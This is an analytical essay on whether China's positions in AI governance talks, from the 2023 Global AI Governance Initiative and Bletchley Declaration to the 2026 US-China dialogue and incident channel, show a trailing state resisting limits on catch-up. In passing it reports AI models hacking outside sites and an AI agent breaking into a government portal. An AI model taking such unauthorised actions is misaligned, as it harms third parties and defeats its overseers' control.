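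Leading and trailing states have opposite interests in a ceiling. In Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China put nearly all their AI chips in data centres that each side can audit, then raise a shared capability ceiling together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says China would agree partly because it is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". Whether they tie depends on how fast the ceiling rises. In the example, China draws level after 16 months if the ceiling starts at the American level and rises by half a month of progress each month, but it never catches up if the ceiling rises by a full month of progress each month.

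Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions that make Plan A attractive to Beijing are the ones most likely to defeat it in Washington. The views of American think tanks support this. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that other countries could use any limit on American companies to catch up or overtake, and NIPP (2026) expects rules proposed by China to hurt the United States disproportionately. If the two countries never agree on a ceiling, it may well be because the United States refused.

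In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of Plan A concedes that China's motive for a deal would weaken if it caught up, while the American motive would grow. This is awkward for the hypothesis, because the same self-interest that would lead a trailing state to delay bargaining over a freeze should make it want to bargain over a ceiling now.

American proposals have tended towards unequal restraint. In August 2026 the think tank IFP recommended preparing to "pace" automated AI research, with restrictions starting only once the research crossed a danger threshold. American companies would presumably cross it first, so the proposal resembles a ceiling, but IFP also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools to extend the American lead. Anthropic argued in May that closing loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". In September its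 chief executive called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi 2026) saw this as a way to preserve American dominance.

Even a slowdown with no new controls could favour the side with more chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. If companies capped the compute they use for research, the United States could still use twice as much for research as China, widen its lead and put the rest towards safety and security. If a ceiling brought Chinese models level with American ones, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies of its models as China could. A Chinese government that cared about total AI power would therefore find the ceiling less attractive than the worked example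 suggests.

The effect of a ceiling also depends on how negotiators measure it. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a ban on training runs above a set amount of compute, under which the country with better algorithms would still get better models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that a limit on capability would be preferable, but treats compute as an available proxy. It would also forbid using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further, when between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴. A cap so far below the frontier would work much like a freeze if the leading state kept its existing models in service.

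A trailing state might accept a limit on its efforts to catch up if it were frightened enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose either to race to superintelligence, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. If the harm from losing control is great enough, both pause. If the harm is smaller, under some conditions the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races on in the hope of overtaking, as the parity hypothesis predicts. But the temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level.

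In Gan's model, near-parity is also a bad time for an agreement. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still 6 months behind could catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Both models rest on assumed payoffs and provide no direct evidence about Beijing, but they suggest that parity removes one obstacle to an agreement and raises another.

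### Hard cases

Shared safety tests take little time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would shift the race by perhaps 1–2%. If China alone lost 2% of its speed, the gap in the example would grow by about a week in a year. The tests would matter more if failing one blocked a release. A standard for safeguards might then delay Chinese companies most, since the documents published with DeepSeek's v4 model omitted safeguards common in American labs. A standard for dangerous capabilities would first affect the strongest models, which are American. Ding told The Economist that data for monitoring safety is hard to distinguish from data useful for development, so the side with more to learn would probably gain from sharing test results. Some in China, however, fear that such an exchange is a ruse to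 obtain Chinese secrets.

Reporting incidents does not change how fast either country develops AI unless a report obliges a developer to stop. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, which would not oblige anyone to stop. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in July 2026 after internal models hacked outside sites. A rule requiring such pauses would currently affect mainly American companies and so help China catch up.

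Inspection does not directly slow AI development, but it would limit China's ability to catch up if inspectors found smuggled chips and Washington tightened its export controls in response. The burden of inspection need not fall mainly on China, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical crisis in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and inspectors work mostly there, because China has so little compute to monitor. Openness can even speed up the trailing state. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan would require frontier companies to open-source their algorithms. The trailing state has more to learn from those algorithms than the leader does.

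A ban on releasing the weights of powerful models would apply the same rule to the United States and China, but it would affect China more because its companies mostly publish their weights. Chinese companies could still train any model they wanted. They would lose users abroad and the chance to build on one another's published models, so the ban would probably slow China's catch-up somewhat, though nobody can say by how much. Beijing would have a weaker complaint about unequal treatment. The Center for American Progress notes that Washington has restricted some American releases while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its vetting framework.

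A ceiling that China cannot verify may be worse for it than no ceiling. If China stopped at the ceiling in the example and the United States secretly carried on, the gap after two years would be 18 months. R Street cites as a precedent the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union violated with a vast secret programme while other parties complied. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much the first side to defect would improve its chance of winning. By that standard, cheating by the side with more chips is more dangerous. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. With a nine-to-one advantage, the missing 1.5% of America's chips would equal more than 13% of China's stock. But a state that had caught up would also have reason to refuse a ceiling it could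 not verify, so a Chinese refusal on these grounds would be evidence of distrust and would not support the parity hypothesis.

### A checklist

These questions apply to any text that China has signed and any offer it has received.

1. Does the text restrict development, or only use? A pure use limit does not bind catch-up.
2. What does it cap: capability, training runs, research compute or chips? A side with an advantage in something the text leaves out can keep its lead there.
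3. Where is the cap relative to each side's present level? If both must stop where they are, it is a freeze. If the trailing state has room to rise to the level at which the leading state stops, it is a common ceiling.
4. How fast would each side move with the text, and how fast without it?
5. Does it make it easier or harder for the trailing state to learn from the leader?
6. What happens to export controls at the same time? An equal slowdown combined with tighter controls is unequal restraint.
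7. Can the trailing state check that the leading state complies, and how much would the leading state gain by cheating?
8. Who made the offer, and who turned it down?

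## The Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration

China drafted the Global AI Governance Initiative itself. Two weeks after announcing it, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. Neither text caps what a model may be able to do, how much compute a developer may use or how many chips a country may own, so neither sets a limit that would constrain a country trying to catch up. Only the Initiative takes a position on two other points in the checklist, access to the leader's knowledge and the future of export controls.

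### The Initiative, clause by clause

In October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Xi announced the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Mission to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General within a week, in its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

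The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) has a short preamble and eleven paragraphs of recommendations. Ten of the eleven begin with "We should", and none has a deadline. The table sorts the clauses by who would have to act on them.

| Who would have to act | What China asks for | Effect on a Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|
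| Developers | Explainable and predictable systems, accurate data, no discrimination, permanent human control | Some cost in staff and time |
| Governments | Tests and rules graded by risk, ethics reviews, privacy laws, caution with military AI, no use of AI to interfere in other countries | Little beyond existing Chinese rules |
| Countries that are ahead (not named) | Equal rights to develop AI, shared knowledge, open-source release, no exclusive groups, monopolies or "unilateral coercive measures" | Faster progress |
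| United Nations members | Talks on an international institution to govern AI, a larger voice for developing countries | None until the institution had powers |

The Initiative's clause on human control could slow a laboratory more than any other clause. In it, China asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, which no developer can guarantee for a very capable model. A strict regulator could therefore use the clause to halt development, starting with the strongest models, which are American. But the Initiative creates no regulator, test or penalty, and China has not treated the clause as a reason to stop anyone's training run.

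In the Initiative, China also recommended a system for testing AI according to its level of risk. China's own rules had required security assessments for many public chatbots since August 2023, largely to control their content, so it was recommending to other governments something Chinese companies already had to do.

The demands on other countries would make a much larger difference. The Initiative objects to the use of "unilateral coercive measures", China's usual term for American sanctions and export controls, to disrupt the AI supply chain. In the worked example in the previous section, chip controls cut China's speed by half. If Washington met this demand, Chinese laboratories would probably gain more than they could lose from all the other clauses together.

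The open-source demand would help Chinese developers as well. In 2023 they could build on models that Meta and other American companies had published. Chinese companies now publish most of their own models, so the demand would require little change from them and a great deal from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The institutional proposal is cautious. China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" about a new body, and it wants decisions by consensus. Any member could then block a rule, so China and the United States could both join without risking a limit they disliked.

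If every government did what the Initiative recommends, the capability gap would shrink. The Initiative is a programme for catching up, with some safety recommendations attached. This is roughly what the parity hypothesis predicts for a trailing state that could write its own text.

### What governments undertook at Bletchley

British officials wanted a statement on the most advanced models that both Washington and Beijing could sign. The official list, in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 28 countries and the EU. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, which brings the number of countries to 29. (Press reports that gave 29 signatories at the time were counting the EU.)

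The signatories agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by accident or by design, and that they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to:

- identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them;
- develop policies on those risks, each in its own country;
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety;
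- meet again in 2024.

Even these undertakings are qualified. Governments would act "as appropriate", and they recognised that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances and law. The signatories said that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing and other measures, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans, and none of this placed an obligation on Chinese companies.

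The most concrete commitment may have been made outside the declaration. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that every country represented had agreed to nominate experts for a scientific report on AI, to be led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The project, which required each government to contribute some of a scientist's time, became the International AI Safety Report.

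Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, had opposed inviting China. In a letter to Sunak quoted by the South China Morning Post, she wrote that "no reasonable person" expected China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit. The summit ultimately produced very few commitments.

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, who spoke at the opening session on 1 November. He said China was willing to talk to all sides about AI safety and contribute to an international mechanism, as Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters. He also said countries of any size had equal rights to develop and use AI, and called for AI technologies to be available "on open source terms". Both points come almost word for word from the Initiative, which his delegation was promoting at the summit, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

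Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, took the remark about equal rights as an allusion to the chip controls. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports his view that the open release of models also benefited China, at a time when some people in the West were turning against open release. China signed the declaration even though it included neither of Wu's demands. The declaration mentions the digital divide and help for developing countries but not open source or export controls.

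### The second day

On 2 November a smaller group agreed on a plan closer to a safety regime. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU, together with ten AI companies, backed government involvement in testing new models before and after release. Governments would ensure that outsiders evaluated frontier models developed in their countries, share the results where safe, and work towards common standards. The group included neither China nor any Chinese company.

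Most of the evidence suggests that Britain did not offer China a place in the testing arrangement. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said on the first day that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. When a journalist asked why China had not been invited to discuss testing, Sunak did not dispute the premise. He replied that it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit, Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported. Seventeen other countries that had signed the declaration, including India and Brazil, were also not part of the testing arrangement. If Britain did offer China a place and China turned it down, that would be a minor refusal.

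Wu was at Bletchley that day. His ministry told Reuters, in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), that he had attended Thursday's high-level meeting, although Britain had not listed him and he was absent from the official photograph. The ministry declined to say why China had not agreed to the testing proposal. China's absence from the agreement should not count as a refusal, because there is no public evidence that Wu was shown the text and turned it down, and Dowden's remark makes that unlikely.

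It would be weak evidence even if it were one, because the arrangement gave no government the power to stop a release and nearly all the models it covered were American.

The follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 is more informative. Britain and South Korea again invited China only to the ministers' meeting and not to the leaders' session the day before, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. This time, though, China's attendance was public. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), lists China among the 19 governments that were the main participants in the ministers' sessions. All of them except China adopted the resulting statement.

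The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) went further than the Bletchley Declaration. In it, 27 countries and the EU planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. Their examples included a model that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons and one that could copy itself without human permission. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The ministers did not set a ceiling or agree on what should happen when a model crossed a threshold, but a common ceiling would need thresholds first.

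China declined the one multilateral text of these years that pointed towards limits on development. This fits the parity hypothesis, but there are at least three reasons not to make much of it. First, American models would have reached any threshold before Chinese ones. Second, the text built on priorities that leaders had discussed the day before without China, and it relied on government AI safety institutes, which China did not yet have. Third, India, Kenya and Rwanda signed, although all three were much further behind. A defender of the hypothesis can fairly reply that Kenya gives up nothing by signing because it has no prospect of overtaking the United States, but this implies that being behind is not enough to make a state refuse.

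Zhipu, an AI company in Beijing, accepted more than its government did. At the same summit it joined 15 other companies in a voluntary promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below a threshold. Each company could set its own thresholds.

### What a signature is worth

One objection to using the Bletchley Declaration as evidence is that it bound nobody. Signing did not stop a trailing state from catching up or require a leading state to give up its lead, so either would sign. If China would have signed whether it was behind or ahead, we cannot infer from its signature whether its position mattered. The American record supports this objection, because the United States was ahead throughout and its responses to such declarations varied.

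| Date | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | signed | signed |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | co-sponsored | proposed |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | attended, did not adopt | adopted |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity-building | proposed | supported |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | signed | did not sign |

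In 2024 the United States and China each proposed a resolution at the UN General Assembly, and each supported the other's. AGORA's *UN General Assembly Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarizes the American resolution as encouraging governments to regulate AI and to use safe systems for development goals. China's resolution was about helping poorer countries build up their own AI. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) records that the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July. The Chinese delegation to the OPCW (2024), the chemical weapons watchdog, counted 143 co-sponsors. Neither resolution is binding or sets any limits on AI.

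At the Paris summit of February 2025, China signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) and the United States and Britain did not, the reverse of what happened at Seoul. The published list has 58 numbered entries, but Estonia appears twice, so the total is 57. A few more states seem to have joined within days, since TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) counted 61.

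The signatories in Paris gave safety one short paragraph, in which they noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits. They did not take up the thresholds that the ministers in Seoul had promised to work on. Most of the rest of the text was about access, energy, jobs and avoiding "market concentration", which in AI mainly means the large American companies. This made the text easier for China to sign than the Seoul one.

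The United States gave no immediate reason for not signing, and a spokesperson for the British prime minister said that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest, according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill. Between the Seoul and Paris summits, the United States had changed presidents but kept its lead. Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, where his vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. If a change of government can decide whether the leading state signs a harmless declaration, no single Chinese signature should be given much weight either.

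The objection therefore holds for the signatures. The Bletchley Declaration, both UN resolutions and the Paris statement do not restrict China's efforts to catch up, but almost every other signatory is equally unrestricted.

### What the demands reveal

A defender of the hypothesis can still point to China's demands in the Initiative. Any country can endorse human control of AI, but a country asks others to share only what it lacks. China used a document on AI governance to ask for chips, knowledge and open models, which a trailing state needs to catch up. On this view, the text shows China's own priorities because China didn't have to persuade anyone else to agree to it.

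This is a reasonable inference about motive. China wants to close the gap and regards the export controls as the main obstacle. But the inference is not enough to support the hypothesis. A government could want better chips and still accept a common ceiling on capability, which would leave it room to use them. The Initiative does not reject a ceiling or any other limit on capability, because nobody had proposed one.

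The demands may also have less to do with AI than they seem to. Beijing objects to sanctions and "exclusive groups" in most areas of foreign policy, and it addresses much of this language to developing countries that have their own complaints about Western technology firms. If China caught up in AI but remained under American export controls, it would presumably still demand their removal.

However, China's principles seem to depend on who holds the advantage. In 2025 it imposed its own export controls on rare earths, metals whose processing it dominates, and used them to put pressure on Washington in the trade dispute. A government that opposed export controls on principle would not have done this. This makes it more likely that China's AI demands reflect its position in AI, though one example from another industry is not conclusive.

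Drexel suggested in 2023, much as McGuire does, that Chinese leaders might press for strict international safety rules if they gave up hope of keeping pace. China did not call for such rules in the Initiative, which is what one would expect if its leaders thought they could still catch up.

China kept the demands in its later texts but adjusted the wording to the audience. The UN resolution of July 2024 needed the consent of nearly everyone, so China reduced them to a call for an "open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment", which an American diplomat could accept without conceding anything about chips. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) put that phrase in its first sentence.

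A year later, on 26 July 2025, China released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. The plan, published in full in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls on governments to "reduce and eliminate technical barriers", build an international open-source community and let non-sensitive technical resources flow freely. It also calls for faster construction of data centres and computing power around the world, which would expand compute rather than limit it.

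Only the tenth point of the plan is mainly about safety. It is more practical than anything in the Initiative, proposing information sharing about threats, emergency responses, and a system for tracing AI services. The plan also backs two UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. Under these measures, a Chinese laboratory might have to file more reports, but it could still train any model it wanted.

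### Xi's speech and the new organisation

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He wanted a consensus-based global framework "at an early date". Loss of control, the possibility that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, is the danger that advocates of limits on AI most often cite.

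The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, sees such statements as a real opening. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects examples from 2017 onwards. In July 2023, for example, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition" between countries and said China was ready to discuss robust rules within the UN.

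MIRI's argument has some merit. Senior Chinese officials have repeatedly raised these risks in public and before foreign audiences, which makes it harder for Beijing to dismiss a proposal for limits as hysteria. But MIRI quotes selectively. It includes Xi's remark on keeping AI under human control but omits his next sentence, a complaint about export controls in which he asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. It also quotes the Initiative on a UN institution but not on coercive measures or equal rights to develop AI. When Chinese leaders call for safety and an end to export controls in the same speech, a listener cannot tell which they would give up to get the other.

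Xi proposed no cap on Chinese or American models. His numerical commitments were all forms of aid. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes, set up centres for AI applications with six regional groupings, and give 30 countries access to a Chinese system for weather warnings. Chinese companies showed no sign of holding back. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that during the conference Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-source model.

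The speech also marked the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Ng and Chan report that Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among the countries that signed the founding agreement with China. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told them WAICO was China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain and India. If Chen is right, WAICO is at least partly a way for China to gather partners outside the American system, and so a response to being left out, like its objection to exclusive groups in 2023.

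WAICO could in principle adopt a limit on AI development. But the United States is not a member, so China would be imposing a limit on itself that did not bind its rival. If the parity hypothesis is right, China will keep the organisation to training, technical standards and aid for as long as the United States stays outside.

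## The Geneva talks of 2024 and the dialogue of 2026

An organisation without the United States cannot limit American AI, so a limit on both countries would have to come from direct talks between them. Officials from the two governments held one meeting on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, and did not return to the subject until September 2026, during trade negotiations. Some American critics cite Geneva as proof that Beijing uses safety talks to ask for chips. If they are right, China openly put catching up ahead of safety, as the parity hypothesis would predict.

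### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The Geneva meeting grew out of the summit between Biden and Xi in Woodside, California, in November 2023. By the American account, the two leaders affirmed that government experts should meet to address the risks of advanced AI. The experts met behind closed doors six months later, and each government published its own summary. The White House issued the American summary, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania posted the Chinese one on social media. The newsletter Geopolitechs published the Chinese summary with an English translation.

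Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included officials from the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, the head of the foreign ministry department that posted the summary, led the Chinese side. Five other Chinese bodies sent officials:

- the Ministry of Science and Technology;
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy;
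- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates chatbots and other online services;
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology;
- the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

| | American summary | Chinese summary |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and each side's other concerns |
| Main message | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and countries should build consensus on this | AI should serve people, and the UN should lead in governing it |
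| Own complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American "restrictions and pressure" in AI |
| Other side's complaint | Left out | Left out |
| What should follow | Open lines of communication | Action on what the leaders had agreed near San Francisco |

Neither summary records an agreement, and neither government had expected one. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, describes the participants as mid-level officials and notes that both countries had set low expectations. The Americans did not explain what misuse they meant. Yang's message about the UN was close to what Xi had announced in the Global AI Governance Initiative seven months earlier. Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024) points out that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States.

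### Did China refuse to discuss safety?

Two years later, McGuire gave a much harsher account of the meeting. He said Washington sent leading technical experts who outlined the areas of greatest shared risk, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. The Economist reports that China refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted the controls.

China certainly complained, since its own government published the complaint. The Chinese wording is stronger than the English, because the word that Geopolitechs translates as "pressure" is closer to "suppression". But the complaint takes up only one sentence of the summary, after longer passages on Chinese principles and the role of the UN, and the foreign ministry uses the same wording to protest about many other subjects. The sentence also doesn't mention chips. Keaten and Chan connected it with the chip controls, which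 is very likely right, but they also noted that Biden had restricted American investment in Chinese AI the previous August. According to RSIS, Washington was also considering controls on the export of AI models themselves, so the Chinese delegation had new restrictions to worry about as well as existing ones.

McGuire is right that a diplomat led the Chinese delegation, and two of the six Chinese bodies deal with foreign affairs. The other four regulate AI or promote it at home. Their presence suggests that China did not send only diplomats, but it does not show that China sent people who could discuss safety tests. Ministries often send staff from their international departments to such meetings, and the summaries name nobody below the chairs. The domestic agencies also had their own reasons to talk about chips, since the industry ministry supports Chinese chipmakers and the planning commission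 helps decide where companies build data centres.

The American summary doesn't identify any technical experts either. It lists departments, including Commerce, which housed both the new US AI Safety Institute and the bureau that enforces the chip controls. The contrast between expert Americans and complaining Chinese therefore depends on McGuire's word. McGuire worked on this policy in government and may well have known who attended, but made the claim while arguing for tighter export controls, and an account of Chinese bad faith helps that argument.

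The reported refusal is harder to reconcile with the two summaries. Both governments said at the time that they had exchanged views on AI risks and how each was managing them. The Biden administration wanted the channel to look worthwhile, so it had some reason to describe even an unproductive meeting politely. An exchange of views can also mean that each delegation reads a prepared statement. China did not refuse to talk about safety, though it may have said little of substance. The public documents do not show which Chinese official spoke about risk, in how much detail, or whether anyone made further discussion conditional on chips.

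McGuire's account and The Economist's also imply different Chinese motives. McGuire writes that Beijing had long sought an AI dialogue as a way to get American technology. A government with that aim would attend talks and ask for the technology. If Beijing had instead made the lifting of controls a precondition, it would have stayed away or stayed silent until Washington complied. China's conduct after Geneva helps show which account is closer to the truth.

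### Why no second round followed

In late August 2024, when Biden's national security adviser visited Beijing, the two governments agreed to hold a second round. China agreed even though Washington had not relaxed its chip controls since May. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, which lists an earlier post about that agreement, describes the Geneva meeting as "setting up the table".

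China had also publicly suspended its nuclear consultations with Washington a month earlier, citing arms sales to Taiwan. It did not announce a suspension of the AI talks, and in November Xi joined Biden in the statement on nuclear weapons.

After that there was little time for further talks. In December 2024 Washington restricted sales to China of the advanced memory that AI chips need. Trump took office in January 2025, and by April the two countries were in a tariff war. It is hard to say how much each of these mattered, but the change of president alone might have been enough to stop the talks. RSIS had warned in May 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend them. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue. There is no sign that China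 ended the talks over chips, which would have been good evidence that it put catching up first.

### From Busan to Washington

When Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, they discussed working together on AI but arranged no talks about it. Their main business was a trade truce, which their negotiators had worked out in Kuala Lumpur a few days before. Under the truce, Washington suspended a rule that extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. China won some relief from export controls without having to offer anything on AI safety, because Washington wanted access to its rare earths.

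The US and Chinese leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold an AI dialogue. China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun afterwards called on the two countries to promote AI development and improve its governance, Xinhua reported. By July they planned to hold the talks in September, before Xi's visit to the United States, according to a Reuters report relayed in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

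The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, 28 months after Geneva. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in the last sentence of a short report on trade. The Chinese commerce ministry later published ten results from that round of trade talks, which Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* reproduces. The AI dialogue is the seventh, after coal, farm products and financial services. The ministry placed the dialogue under the existing trade mechanism, with He and Bessent in charge, and called the New York exchange the first. It evidently regarded this as a new dialogue, not the second round promised in 2024.

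The move to the trade talks matters for chip export controls. Yang was a department head in the foreign ministry who could protest against the controls but had little to offer in exchange for lifting them. He Lifeng is a vice-premier who also negotiates over tariffs and rare earths, so he and Bessent can trade a concession in one field for one in another. In May, McGuire had recommended instead that Washington confine the dialogue to safety and exclude export controls from it.

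Bessent told CNBC he hoped the two governments would develop protocols and agree on the main risks, such as AI agents escaping control and non-state actors using AI for cyberattacks, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He also said Washington had proposed a way for the two sides to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

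Trump and Xi endorsed both the dialogue and the incident channel at their summit in Washington later that week. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", or "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. In the extracts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Chinese text is nearly identical, except that it uses "AI" throughout. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to adopt the new name. The Americans expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026".

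*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Three days after the summit ended, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

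### The incident channel

Both governments promised a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, but neither defined an incident. If an American model broke into a Chinese bank's computers, Washington would presumably use the channel. If the same model did something equally alarming inside its developer's own test network, American officials would find no guidance in either text on whether to warn Beijing. Berkowitz also found it unclear what kind of notification each side would owe the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

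Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* had already argued that each country needs agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response, and that without them an endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". The 1963 hotline needed less preparation, because a head of government could recognise a nuclear crisis without a technical definition.

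The channel would not slow China's catch-up and might help it slightly. Many of the incidents that became public in 2026 involved American models, such as the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government portal in June, so American officials would probably have more to report. China's acceptance therefore fits the parity hypothesis, but it is weak evidence because the leading state, which proposed the channel, would not have to slow down either.

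Washington did not offer a limit on AI development at the summit, so Beijing did not have to reject one, whatever its view. On the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Roytburg. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

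### Shenzhen and the missing November session

Bessent set out a more ambitious programme for November. In a speech in New York on the 10th, he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This would have gone further than the Geneva talks, where each government described its general approach. China could have contributed its experience of assessing chatbots, but it would probably have gained more than the United States because it had more to learn.

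Two days later a China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), supported the dialogue but accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. The Chinese summary of the Geneva talks had also combined support for dialogue with objections to the controls.

On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour, amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. In the same account, Trump named "super intelligence", farm products and energy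 as areas for more cooperation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish some minimum guardrails but does not specify what these would require. Bessent later described an understanding on military decisions as well.

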